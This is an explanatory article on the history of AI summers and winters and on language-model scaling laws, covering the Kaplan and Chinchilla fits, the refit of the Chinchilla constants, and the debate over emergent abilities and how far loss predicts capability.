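# Scaling laws and the idea of an AI summer: how long AI progress and investment may last, and who will hold powerful AI

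## What is an AI summer, and what do scaling laws have to do with it?

An AI summer is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) advances quickly, finds broad commercial use and attracts rising investment. In an AI winter, funding and interest collapse because AI has disappointed its funders. Researchers use these terms to describe the field's history since the 1950s. The current summer began around 2012 and sped up after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

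Whether an AI summer lasts depends largely on whether it can pay for itself. More computing power (compute) produces better AI models, better models earn revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. OpenAI's chief financial officer has made this case in public several times. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) opens with the wide adoption of ChatGPT. Its closing lines, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending*, move from infrastructure to innovation, then to adoption, and finally to "Revenue funds the next leap." Business Chief's *Open AI CFO* quotes her as wanting "revenue, reinvestment and capability" to advance together. Later that year, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) added that better products also bring more usage, from which the company learns how to improve its systems. These are the company's own statements,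 partly meant to reassure investors. They describe how the cycle should work and are weak evidence that each round pays for the next.

Scaling leads to further investment in four steps, any of which can fail while the others hold. First, training a model with more compute and data reduces its prediction errors. Second, smaller errors let the model do more useful things. Third, useful models attract paying customers. Fourth, developers spend the revenue on more chips and data centres. Developers must commit to this hardware well before the customers arrive, so investors and lenders fund it for as long as they expect the first three steps to hold.

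A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. A developer can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results and estimate how well a much larger model will do before paying for it. Backers of AI in 1965 or 1985 had no such curve and relied on researchers' promises. Developers can't use the curve to forecast sales, though, even if it predicts error precisely.

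### Two earlier summers and how they ended

Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, divides the history of AI into three summers separated by two winters. *The Third AI Summer* (Kautz, 2020), his prize lecture to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), distinguishes the summers by the source of their optimism: general problem solving in the first, knowledge engineering in the second and machine learning in the third. His slides for a later talk of the same title (Kautz, 2021) date the first summer, labelled "Irrational Exuberance", to 1948–1966 and the first winter to 1967–1977. In his account, enthusiasm, funding and technical approach move in cycles, and each summer leaves some lasting insights.

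Programs for general problem solving searched for a sequence of logical steps that reached a goal. Governments paid for much of this work. In the 1960s, the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, gave leading laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. Governments also funded machine translation, especially after a 1954 demonstration in which a computer translated 49 selected Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. In 1966, an American advisory committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the National Research Council ended its support after spending about $20 million.

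DARPA lost patience next, and in 1974 it cancelled a $3 million-a-year speech recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University. The agency had hoped for a system that would take a pilot's spoken commands, but the one the researchers built understood English only when the words came in a particular order. The roboticist Hans Moravec later said that colleagues had promised DARPA too much, then promised even more in their next proposal because they felt unable to promise less.

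In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI had failed to reach its stated goals, and research there shrank to a few universities. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten choices at each step, a three-step problem has 1,000 possible paths and a ten-step problem has ten billion, so a method that solves a toy puzzle becomes impractical on a real problem. Lighthill was in effect arguing that difficulty scales so much faster than problem size that no likely increase in computing power would catch up. The first summer ended because the scaling and capability links described above failed, and commercial revenue had little to do with it.

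The dates and severity of the first AI winter are uncertain. By Kautz's dates, it began six years before the Lighthill report, while other accounts place it from 1974 to 1980. The main American interest group for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978, which would be surprising if the field were collapsing. The funding cuts fell on a few large laboratories and projects. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, points out that AI insiders wrote most of the histories, usually from an American point of view, and those who had lost grants may well have generalised from their own experience.

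The second summer was based on expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as a large set of rules. The best known, XCON, configured computer orders for the manufacturer Digital Equipment and by one estimate saved it $40 million over six years. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, an $850 million effort to build machines that could converse and reason. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. By 1985 companies around the world were spending over a billion dollars on AI, most of it on in-house departments.

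Much of that software ran on LISP machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language LISP. In 1987 the market for them collapsed because ordinary workstations had become powerful enough to do the same work for less, and an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared within about a year. The expert systems themselves could not learn, were costly to update, and could give absurd answers to unusual inputs. New management at DARPA cut AI spending sharply from 1987, and the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with its original goals unmet. This time revenue fell short, because the programs worked only in a narrow range of cases and too few customers found them worth the cost of keeping.

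### The warning of 1984

Some researchers had expected trouble. At AAAI's 1984 conference in Austin, Texas, a panel discussed whether expectations had risen too high. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), contains an early use of the phrase "AI Winter". No speaker described the chain reaction that many later accounts attribute to the panel, in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, funders then make severe cuts, and serious research ends. An older version of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* credits this warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, and other retellings credit Schank and John McDermott. Minsky was not on the panel, and McDermott argued against the idea that disappointment would end funding.

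Another McDermott, Drew McDermott of Yale University, described what an AI winter might look like. In his worst case, the Strategic Computing Initiative would fail within five years because its autonomous vehicles did not drive. The Japanese government would pull out, every start-up would go under, the large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the AI label. He thought even a milder version of this was unlikely, but he wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public as a precaution.

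Schank, also at Yale, was more worried. He called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and thought the danger came from big business. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than anyone could train people to staff them. He expected those groups to produce less than their employers hoped, and company presidents to then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, far above the agency staff who understood the research. He also feared that start-ups and product work would draw people away from the unsolved scientific problems until the field entered the "dark ages" of the panel's title.

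John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon described four kinds of false expectation, about which tasks AI could do, how much training its builders needed, how often projects would succeed and how well finished systems would perform. In each case he expected disappointed customers to become better informed and carry on. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shake-out among companies while government funding held steady or grew. He said, from second-hand knowledge, that DARPA had cut its speech-recognition programme in the 1970s because of agency politics and a wish to fund newer things. He saw no chance of a repeat.

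What happened was closer to the worst case than to Ohlander's forecast. The LISP machine market fell three years later, DARPA cut its programme, and by the mid-2000s many researchers were calling their work "machine learning" or "informatics", partly to avoid the stigma. Schank's mechanism has held up better than the chain reaction that later writers attributed to him. The second summer ended because buyers and agency managers no longer thought AI was worth the money, not because of bad press. The boom that McDermott and colleagues were discussing resembles the present one in that large companies paid for it in the hope of later returns.

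### The other "AI summer"

In March 2023 the phrase gained a second meaning, nearly the opposite of the first. A participant in a private chat, known as gwillen, made an offhand remark about a summer in which people enjoy the AI they already have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, quoted the remark publicly on 16 March. Six days later the phrase appeared in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They argued that society could meanwhile "reap the rewards" of existing systems and have time to adapt. At the end of the letter, they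 called for "a long AI summer" rather than a rush "unprepared into a fall".

The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause asked for less than its reputation suggests. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not seek to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. A year later, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) reported more than 30,000 signatures. Yudkowsky wanted a stricter limit, and on Lex Fridman's podcast he spoke of going "this far and no further", with no larger training runs and no date for resuming them.

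In *AI Summer Harvest*, a short post from the weeks after the letter, the AI safety blogger Cleo Nardo noted that "AI summer" already meant fast AI development and, to avoid confusion, proposed "AI summer harvest" for the new idea. The name reflects Nardo's argument that a laboratory gains nothing by scaling up models faster than the economy can turn them into products, just as a farmer gains nothing by sowing faster than the crop can come in.

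In an AI summer, developers spend the revenue from today's models on training stronger ones. They still have customers and revenue in an AI summer harvest, but they do not carry out the larger training run.

### How a model is made, in a few terms

A small imaginary language model can illustrate most of the technical terms behind these arguments. A language model is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. A formula that estimates a flat's rent as a price per square metre times the area, plus a fixed sum, has two parameters. The imaginary model has one billion.

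The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "unsinkable" might become "un", "sink" and "able". The unit of work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 1.5 × 2.4. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so about two billion FLOP for this model. Training on a token costs about three times that, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter. If the developer trains the model on 20 billion tokens, the total comes to 6 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That total is the training compute. (Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed and not an amount.)

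Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The model receives some real text, such as "The ferry left the", and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the real next word was "harbour" and the model gave it 25%. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly so that "harbour" would get a slightly higher probability. It repeats this across the whole body of text.

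The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, 50% gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. Developers average the loss over text that they held back from training, so that memorising does not help. The average never reaches zero, because even a perfect predictor could not know whether the writer would choose "harbour" or "quay". Small changes are hard to interpret. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens has risen from about 13.5% to 15%, which does not show whether the model can now draft a contract.

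Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the model on whether its attempts succeed or fail. For example, the developer might ask the model to write a program that sorts a list of dates, let it try ten times, and run automatic tests on each attempt. If three attempts pass, training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in those three. The developer needs a reliable way to check answers, but doesn't have to supply a correct one for the model to copy.

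Inference is the use of the finished model. A reply of 500 tokens from the imaginary model takes about 10¹² FLOP, so some 120 million replies use as much compute as the whole training run, and a popular service can pass that number quickly. If the model first writes 9,500 tokens of reasoning, the same reply takes twenty times as much compute. Inference brings in revenue, but part of that revenue has to pay for the compute it uses.

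A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains models at or near the best current capability. A retailer that rents an OpenAI model to answer customers' emails is not a frontier developer, although its payments help fund OpenAI's next training run.

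## What do scaling laws predict, and how far do they reach?

The scaling laws researchers have fitted to language models are power laws. Multiplying the parameters, data or compute by a fixed factor always reduces the loss by the same proportion. If ten times the compute removes 30% of the avoidable error, another tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left. On a chart with tenfold steps along both axes, the points form a straight line, which developers can extend past the largest model trained so far.

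### The first measurements

Before modern large language models existed, researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured these curves for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained leading models in each field on subsets of a dataset, roughly doubling the amount of data each time and searching for the best model size at each step. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data.

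The curves differed greatly in steepness, which the exponent of the power law measures. With an exponent p, halving the error takes 2^(1/p) times as much data. Speech recognition had an exponent of about 0.30, so halving the error would take roughly ten times the data. Models that predicted the next word had an exponent of about 0.066, so halving the loss would take some 39,000 times the data. Most earlier theory predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, with which halving the error would take only four times or twice the data. Hestness and colleagues could not explain the gap.

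Changing the network design moved a curve up or down but barely altered its slope. The team also expected every curve to flatten at both ends, because a model with very little data can only guess, and a model with enough data reaches an error floor that more data won't lower. They found such a floor in toy problems, but none of their real tasks reached one.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) studied the Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. The researchers trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, using between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. Changing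 the network's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varied by a factor of 40. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude and showed no sign of bending.

The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, concluded from these fits that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times as large but train it on only about twice as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Over the next two years, developers of the largest models also increased model size much more than training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020 and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion in 2022, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

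### Why Chinchilla led to different advice

In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that too much of this growth had gone into larger models and too little into more training text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to find the best division of compute between model size and data. In the method that is easiest to picture, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving smaller models more text so that every run within a budget used the same amount of compute. When they plotted loss against model size, each budget produced a U-shaped curve whose lowest point marked the best size for that budget.

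All three methods implied that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute would increase each by a factor of about 3.2. DeepMind had trained its largest model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and it took much less compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that these were their only two comparable runs at large scale. They had also improved the training method slightly between the two, so the division of compute may not explain all of the difference.

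The OpenAI and DeepMind teams disagreed for several reasons. One is the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers choose in advance how to lower this rate over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models and read off losses partway through. A model in the middle of a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short runs looked worse than they were. As a result, small budgets appeared to favour small models trained for longer, and the best model size seemed to grow faster with budget than it does.

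Kaplan and colleagues also worked with smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the models Hoffmann and colleagues used at DeepMind had more than 500 million. The DeepMind team found that the line of best results bends slightly as models grow, so fitting it to small models leads to different recommendations than fitting it to large ones.

How parameters are counted also mattered. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into numbers the network can process. This table takes up a large share of a small model but little of a big one, so leaving it out makes models appear to grow faster than they do. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the disagreement in their own experiments by including or excluding the embeddings. They credit the explanation to earlier work,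 including *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024).

The dispute shows that a scaling law can be wrong even when it is fitted to careful measurements. Both teams found smooth curves, but for two years developers split the compute in their largest training runs in a way that turned out to be inefficient.

### The formula, and what it costs to halve the error

In their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a single formula to all their runs:

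L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, since N parameters can't capture every pattern in language even after unlimited training. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text in a finite number of steps. A and B set how large the penalties are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The penalties together are the reducible loss, the only part that scaling can remove.

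The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, Gopher has a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, while Chinchilla's are 0.08 and 0.16. By making the model a quarter of the size, DeepMind accepted a size penalty 0.03 higher in exchange for a data penalty 0.09 lower.

To find the effect of compute, recall that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed budget C, D equals C/(6N), and a larger model therefore has to make do with less text. At the best division, moving a little compute from data to size (or back) no longer lowers the loss. Setting the derivative of L with respect to N to zero expresses this condition as

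αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio to each other along the line of best results. Substituting D = C/(6N) into this condition and solving for N gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Raising N to the power −α then shows how fast the size penalty falls as compute grows. The data penalty falls at the same rate because the ratio between them is fixed, so

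L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent αβ/(α+β) is about 0.154. Doubling the compute removes about 10% of the reducible loss, and using ten times as much compute removes about 30%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or roughly 90, times the compute.

Chinchilla's training run used about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. On the published constants, the best possible model for that budget would have a reducible loss of 0.24 and a total loss of 1.93. Halving the reducible loss would take about 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and lower the total loss to 1.81. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right next token would rise from 14.5% to 16.4%.

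### How much depends on the fit

Two years after Chinchilla, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce the formula. They didn't have DeepMind's raw results, so they estimated the results of 240 runs from a chart in the paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the published constants fitted these points badly, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Their program for finding the best constants had also stopped too early, because they had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. They have since confirmed this second mistake, which also explains why their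 reported error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have required some 600,000 training runs.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size coefficient, A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| Data coefficient, B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| Size exponent, α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Exponent on compute (calculated) | 0.154 | 0.178 |
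| Compute needed to halve reducible loss (calculated) | 91 times | 49 times |
| Best reducible loss at Chinchilla's budget (calculated) | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Best total loss at 91 times that budget (calculated) | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The refit nearly halves the increase in compute needed to halve the reducible loss. Rounding explains little of that difference, because the unrounded exponents still imply about 88 times as much compute. Most of the difference comes from the search that stopped early.

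The refit also puts the floor higher, so less of the loss is reducible, and halving that part lowers the total loss by less. As the last row of the table shows, the refit predicts a higher total loss than the published constants do for the same very large budget. Quoting only the exponent, or only the factor of 49, can make the refit sound more optimistic than it is.

The refit's estimates also have error margins. Shifting both exponents by one standard error in the same direction changes the factor of 49 to about 40 or about 60, depending on the direction. The data coefficient is much less certain, with a standard error of nearly 1,300 on an estimate of 2,085.

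The guidance on dividing compute between model size and data has held up better than the formula's constants. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, which matched two of its three estimation methods, but the formula it published from the third implied about 70. The refitted formula gives about 20, in agreement with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite other teams who found that size and data should grow roughly together. One of those teams got the best results from fewer tokens per parameter when the text was of higher quality. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the general guidance on dividing compute.

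Many developers deliberately depart from the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company with many users also has to pay for inference, which costs less with a smaller model. On the refitted constants, halving Chinchilla's size and doubling its training text would raise the loss by only about 0.005 and cut the cost of each reply roughly in half.

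### Why optimists and pessimists cite the same curve

Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla's compute budget and increases it tenfold three times. The published constants imply that the reducible loss falls from 0.24 to 0.17, then 0.12, then 0.08. If the first run cost $10 million and the price of compute stayed the same, the last would cost $10 billion.

Optimists point out that the curve has continued through enormous increases in scale, and that each tenfold increase still removes the same share of the remaining error. This regularity also lets developers estimate a model's performance before paying to train it. The AI researcher Sam Bowman, quoted by Willison (2023), called such precise prediction unusual in the history of software and "a powerful tool for driving investment". He argued that research teams could propose training runs costing many millions of dollars and be reasonably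 confident of getting an economically valuable system.

Pessimists point out that each improvement costs a multiple of the one before and is smaller in absolute terms. In the example, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.07 for an extra $90 million, and the third lowers it by less than 0.04 for an extra $9 billion. Kaplan and colleagues themselves noted that a power law means diminishing returns.

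Both descriptions are correct, because under a power law each equal proportional gain requires a larger absolute increase in compute. The disagreement is about things the curve leaves out, such as the price of compute. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) suggests reading the compute in the formula as "logical compute", an abstract amount of work that ignores how a machine carries it out. The practical resources needed to reach a given point on the curve can then change without moving the curve. If chips and software improve fast enough, a developer might get the next tenfold increase in compute without spending ten times as much money.

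Another question is how much a lower loss matters in practice. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth loss curve could hide large qualitative changes in ability, and loss may not track ability at all.

### Where extrapolation becomes unreliable

Researchers can't measure the floor, E, directly, so they infer it from how the curve bends as models improve. All the available runs are some distance above it. A small error in E matters more as the reducible loss shrinks. At Chinchilla's budget, the total losses predicted by the published constants and the refit differ by about 0.04. With unlimited compute and data, they would differ by almost 0.13, which is more than half of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the published constants. E also depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so 1.69 is not a fixed value for English.

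Kaplan and colleagues left out the floor and fitted power laws to the total loss, as though it could fall to zero. Their compute exponent of 0.050 implies that halving the total loss takes about a million times the compute. That figure is not comparable with the factors of 91 and 49, which apply only to the reducible part of the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues show that ignoring the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

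Kaplan and colleagues knew that their scaling laws had to fail somewhere. Beyond about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP and a trillion parameters, their compute law predicted lower losses than their data law allowed, given how slowly they thought the data should grow. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, though their estimate of it was uncertain by about ten times either way. Developers nearly reached it within one or two generations of models, when DeepMind trained Chinchilla just over two years later with about two-thirds of that compute. Hoffmann's formula avoids the contradiction because it includes a minimum loss and lets the data grow as fast as the model.

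DeepMind also extrapolated a long way, from fixed-budget experiments of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to Chinchilla, which used nearly 200 times as much. Its prediction about how to divide compute between model size and training data succeeded, which is good evidence for the prediction at that distance. But at high compute, the best model size grew a little more slowly than a straight line would suggest. Hoffmann and colleagues left this bend out of their formula, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for very large models.

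#### When the text runs out

The formula also implies a limit for a developer who can buy more chips but can't find more text. On the published constants, any model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens has a data penalty of 0.16, however large it is. Even an infinitely large model would still have a loss of 1.85, compared with Chinchilla's 1.94. To keep the best balance between model size and training data, a developer needs ten times the text for every hundredfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. The later discussion of supply considers whether that much text exists.

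A developer can also reuse text, but the formula does not cover this case because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that went through their data less than once. A model that sees too little text for its size can memorise it instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a performance penalty of this kind.

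In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) are more hopeful about reusing text. They argue that the number of training steps limits pretraining more than the number of different tokens does. Once a dataset is good and varied enough, they think, further passes over the same text could keep lowering the loss. They infer this from their theory and present it as a possibility, so it is weaker evidence than training runs with repeated text would be. Forecasters can't simply count repeated text as part of D until it is known how much repeated tokens lower the loss.

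#### When several formulas fit

Besiroglu and colleagues changed the constants but kept the formula, while other researchers have changed the formula too. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed scaling studies and found that researchers differ in which equation they fit, how they train their models and how they estimate the constants. Any of these choices may change the resulting law, and so the recommended number of tokens per parameter.

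A formula can fit existing runs very well and still predict new ones badly. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with an alternative that combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws. On Farseer, a large collection of runs, Hoffmann's formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss and the alternative for 99.8%. For models larger than those used for the fit, Hoffmann's formula has about three times the alternative's error, but the two do almost equally badly in the furthest extrapolation. Barkeshli and colleagues advise against using Hoffmann's formula at all, because it has little theoretical support and a small neural network predicted their losses more accurately.

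Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models describe the same data about equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the idea to scaling laws. The effect matters a great deal when forecasting the results of a thousandfold increase in scale, because scaling laws that fit the existing data about equally well can give very different predictions at that size. They will nearly agree about a run twice the size of the last one, so the effect matters little to a developer planning that run.

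### Why is there a power law at all?

A good explanation of scaling laws would tell researchers which fits to trust and how far. The most common explanations start from the data. Some words, facts and skills are very common in text and many more are rare, with frequencies that follow a power law. If a model learns the common ones first, it has to learn rarer ones to keep improving, and its loss falls as a power of its size or the amount of training data. On this view, the scaling law's exponent depends on the data.

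Barkeshli and colleagues tested the idea by training small Transformers on sequences that contain no power law. They generated the sequences by walking at random through a network of about 8,000 points and some 50,000 random links, which contains no power law either. The models learned to predict the next point, and they still improved along power laws, which fitted the results many times better than exponential curves did. Scaling therefore does not require power laws in the data, though they may contribute to it in language models.

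The same team then trained models on progressively simpler imitations of language, ending with text in which each word depends only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. This suggests that at least the exponent for model size depends on what the model is learning.

Liu and Gore take the opposite position. They argue that the exponents of today's language models are universal, meaning that the general design of the models fixes them and the details of the data don't affect them. Their account has three parts:

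- The last step of a language model, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities. As the model becomes more confident of the right answer, the signal that it learns from weakens, and the loss falls with the cube root of training time.
- A model represents more concepts than it has separate dimensions for, so the concepts interfere with one another. This error falls in proportion to the width of the network.
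- The layers of the network each make similar small corrections, and their errors average out. This error falls in proportion to the number of layers.

When a developer chooses the width and number of layers well, the errors from both shrink in inverse proportion to the cube root of the parameter count. In Hoffmann's formula, this means α = β = 1/3. The derivation above then gives a compute exponent of 1/6, so halving the reducible loss takes 2⁶, or 64, times as much compute. The published Chinchilla constants give a factor of 91, and the refit gives 49.

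Liu and Gore's formula agrees well with losses from three families of models, including the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. This agreement is a weaker test than it may appear, because Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance for their main fits and left out runs with too little training. The Chinchilla refit shows that moderately different exponents can describe much the same data. Liu and Gore call universality a hypothesis that needs more verification.

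The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and Gore's explanation applies when one continuation is much more likely than the rest, but a walker in Barkeshli's random network has about 13 equally likely next steps. The experiments on simplified language are harder to reconcile with universal exponents, but they used very small models, often with only two layers, and Liu and Gore derived their formula for large, well-trained ones. Neither group has shown what happens to a frontier model's exponents when its developer changes the data.

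The answer would affect how much developers can gain from research as opposed to spending. If the exponents are fixed, better data and network designs can only lower the coefficients. With a compute exponent of 1/6, a design that cut the coefficient by 10% would reach the same loss with about 47% less compute, but halving the reducible loss would still take 64 times as much compute. If researchers could raise the exponent to 1/5, each halving would take 32 times as much. Hestness and colleagues were looking for a way to steepen the curve in 2017 and had not found one.

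## Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

The loss is an average over every token in a test text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any job a customer would pay for. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and ten of them are the answers to sums. If a new model raises the probability it gives those ten from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by 0.022. Another model could get the same fall by raising the probability of every token by about 2% of its previous value. Both models would have the same loss on a scaling curve, but only the first has become good at sums.

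Models with lower loss are usually more capable, which is why developers track loss closely. But a formula that predicts loss does not predict which abilities a model will gain or when.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Suppose a shop wants a model to move its stock records into new software. The job takes ten steps, and a mistake at any step spoils the result. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes the job with probability p¹⁰. Suppose also that each generation of the model makes half as many mistakes as the last.

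| Generation | Error rate per step | Average steps right, out of ten | Whole job right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2 | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 40% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 8 | 11% |
| 4 | 10% | 9 | 35% |
| 5 | 5% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 9.75 | 78% |

A shopkeeper who checks only the finished records sees two useless generations, then three in which the success rate climbs to 60%, although marking each step would show gradual progress from the start. A small test can also hide progress. On 100 jobs, the second generation has a slightly better than even chance of completing none, so it may look no better than the first.

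The steps in a real job are rarely independent. A model that checks its own work can recover from a mistake, which makes long jobs easier than they appear in the table. But if the model can't do one of the ten steps, getting better at the other nine doesn't help the shop.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such jumps. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then did much better.

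Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied a year later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the scoring rule often created the jump. Under exact match, a sum earns a point only if every digit is right, so the sum is like the shop's ten-step job. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved gradually. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of them exact match.

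Their argument explains many of the jumps, but not all of them. Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. And even where the argument holds, a customer who needs the correct total gains little from a model that gets four digits out of five right.

It is also easier to fit a smooth curve to known results than to forecast from one. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will make errors on 5% of steps, and the true rate is 2.5%. For a ten-step job, the forecast of 60% success is too low but still useful, since the model succeeds 78% of the time. For a 100-step job, the forecast is 0.6% success and the actual rate is 8%. The developer might drop a product at the first rate and launch it at the second.

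### How well can researchers predict a test score?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results to see how often scores on particular tasks follow a predictable trend as models scale. Scores did so on as few as 39% of tasks. On others, researchers have seen sudden jumps, scores that fall as models grow, and U-shaped curves in which scores fall and then recover. The 39% figure depends on the choice of tasks and the definition of reliable, so it isn't an estimate for useful work in general.

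Two of the three researchers returned to the problem with a larger team in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). They predict only the loss because, they explain, forecasting test scores involves all the same difficulties plus others that come from the later stages of training and from the tests themselves. To link loss to ability, they rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they had the same pretraining data, even if they differ in size, design or how they split text into tokens. Lourie and colleagues call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence", and their main experiments assume it.

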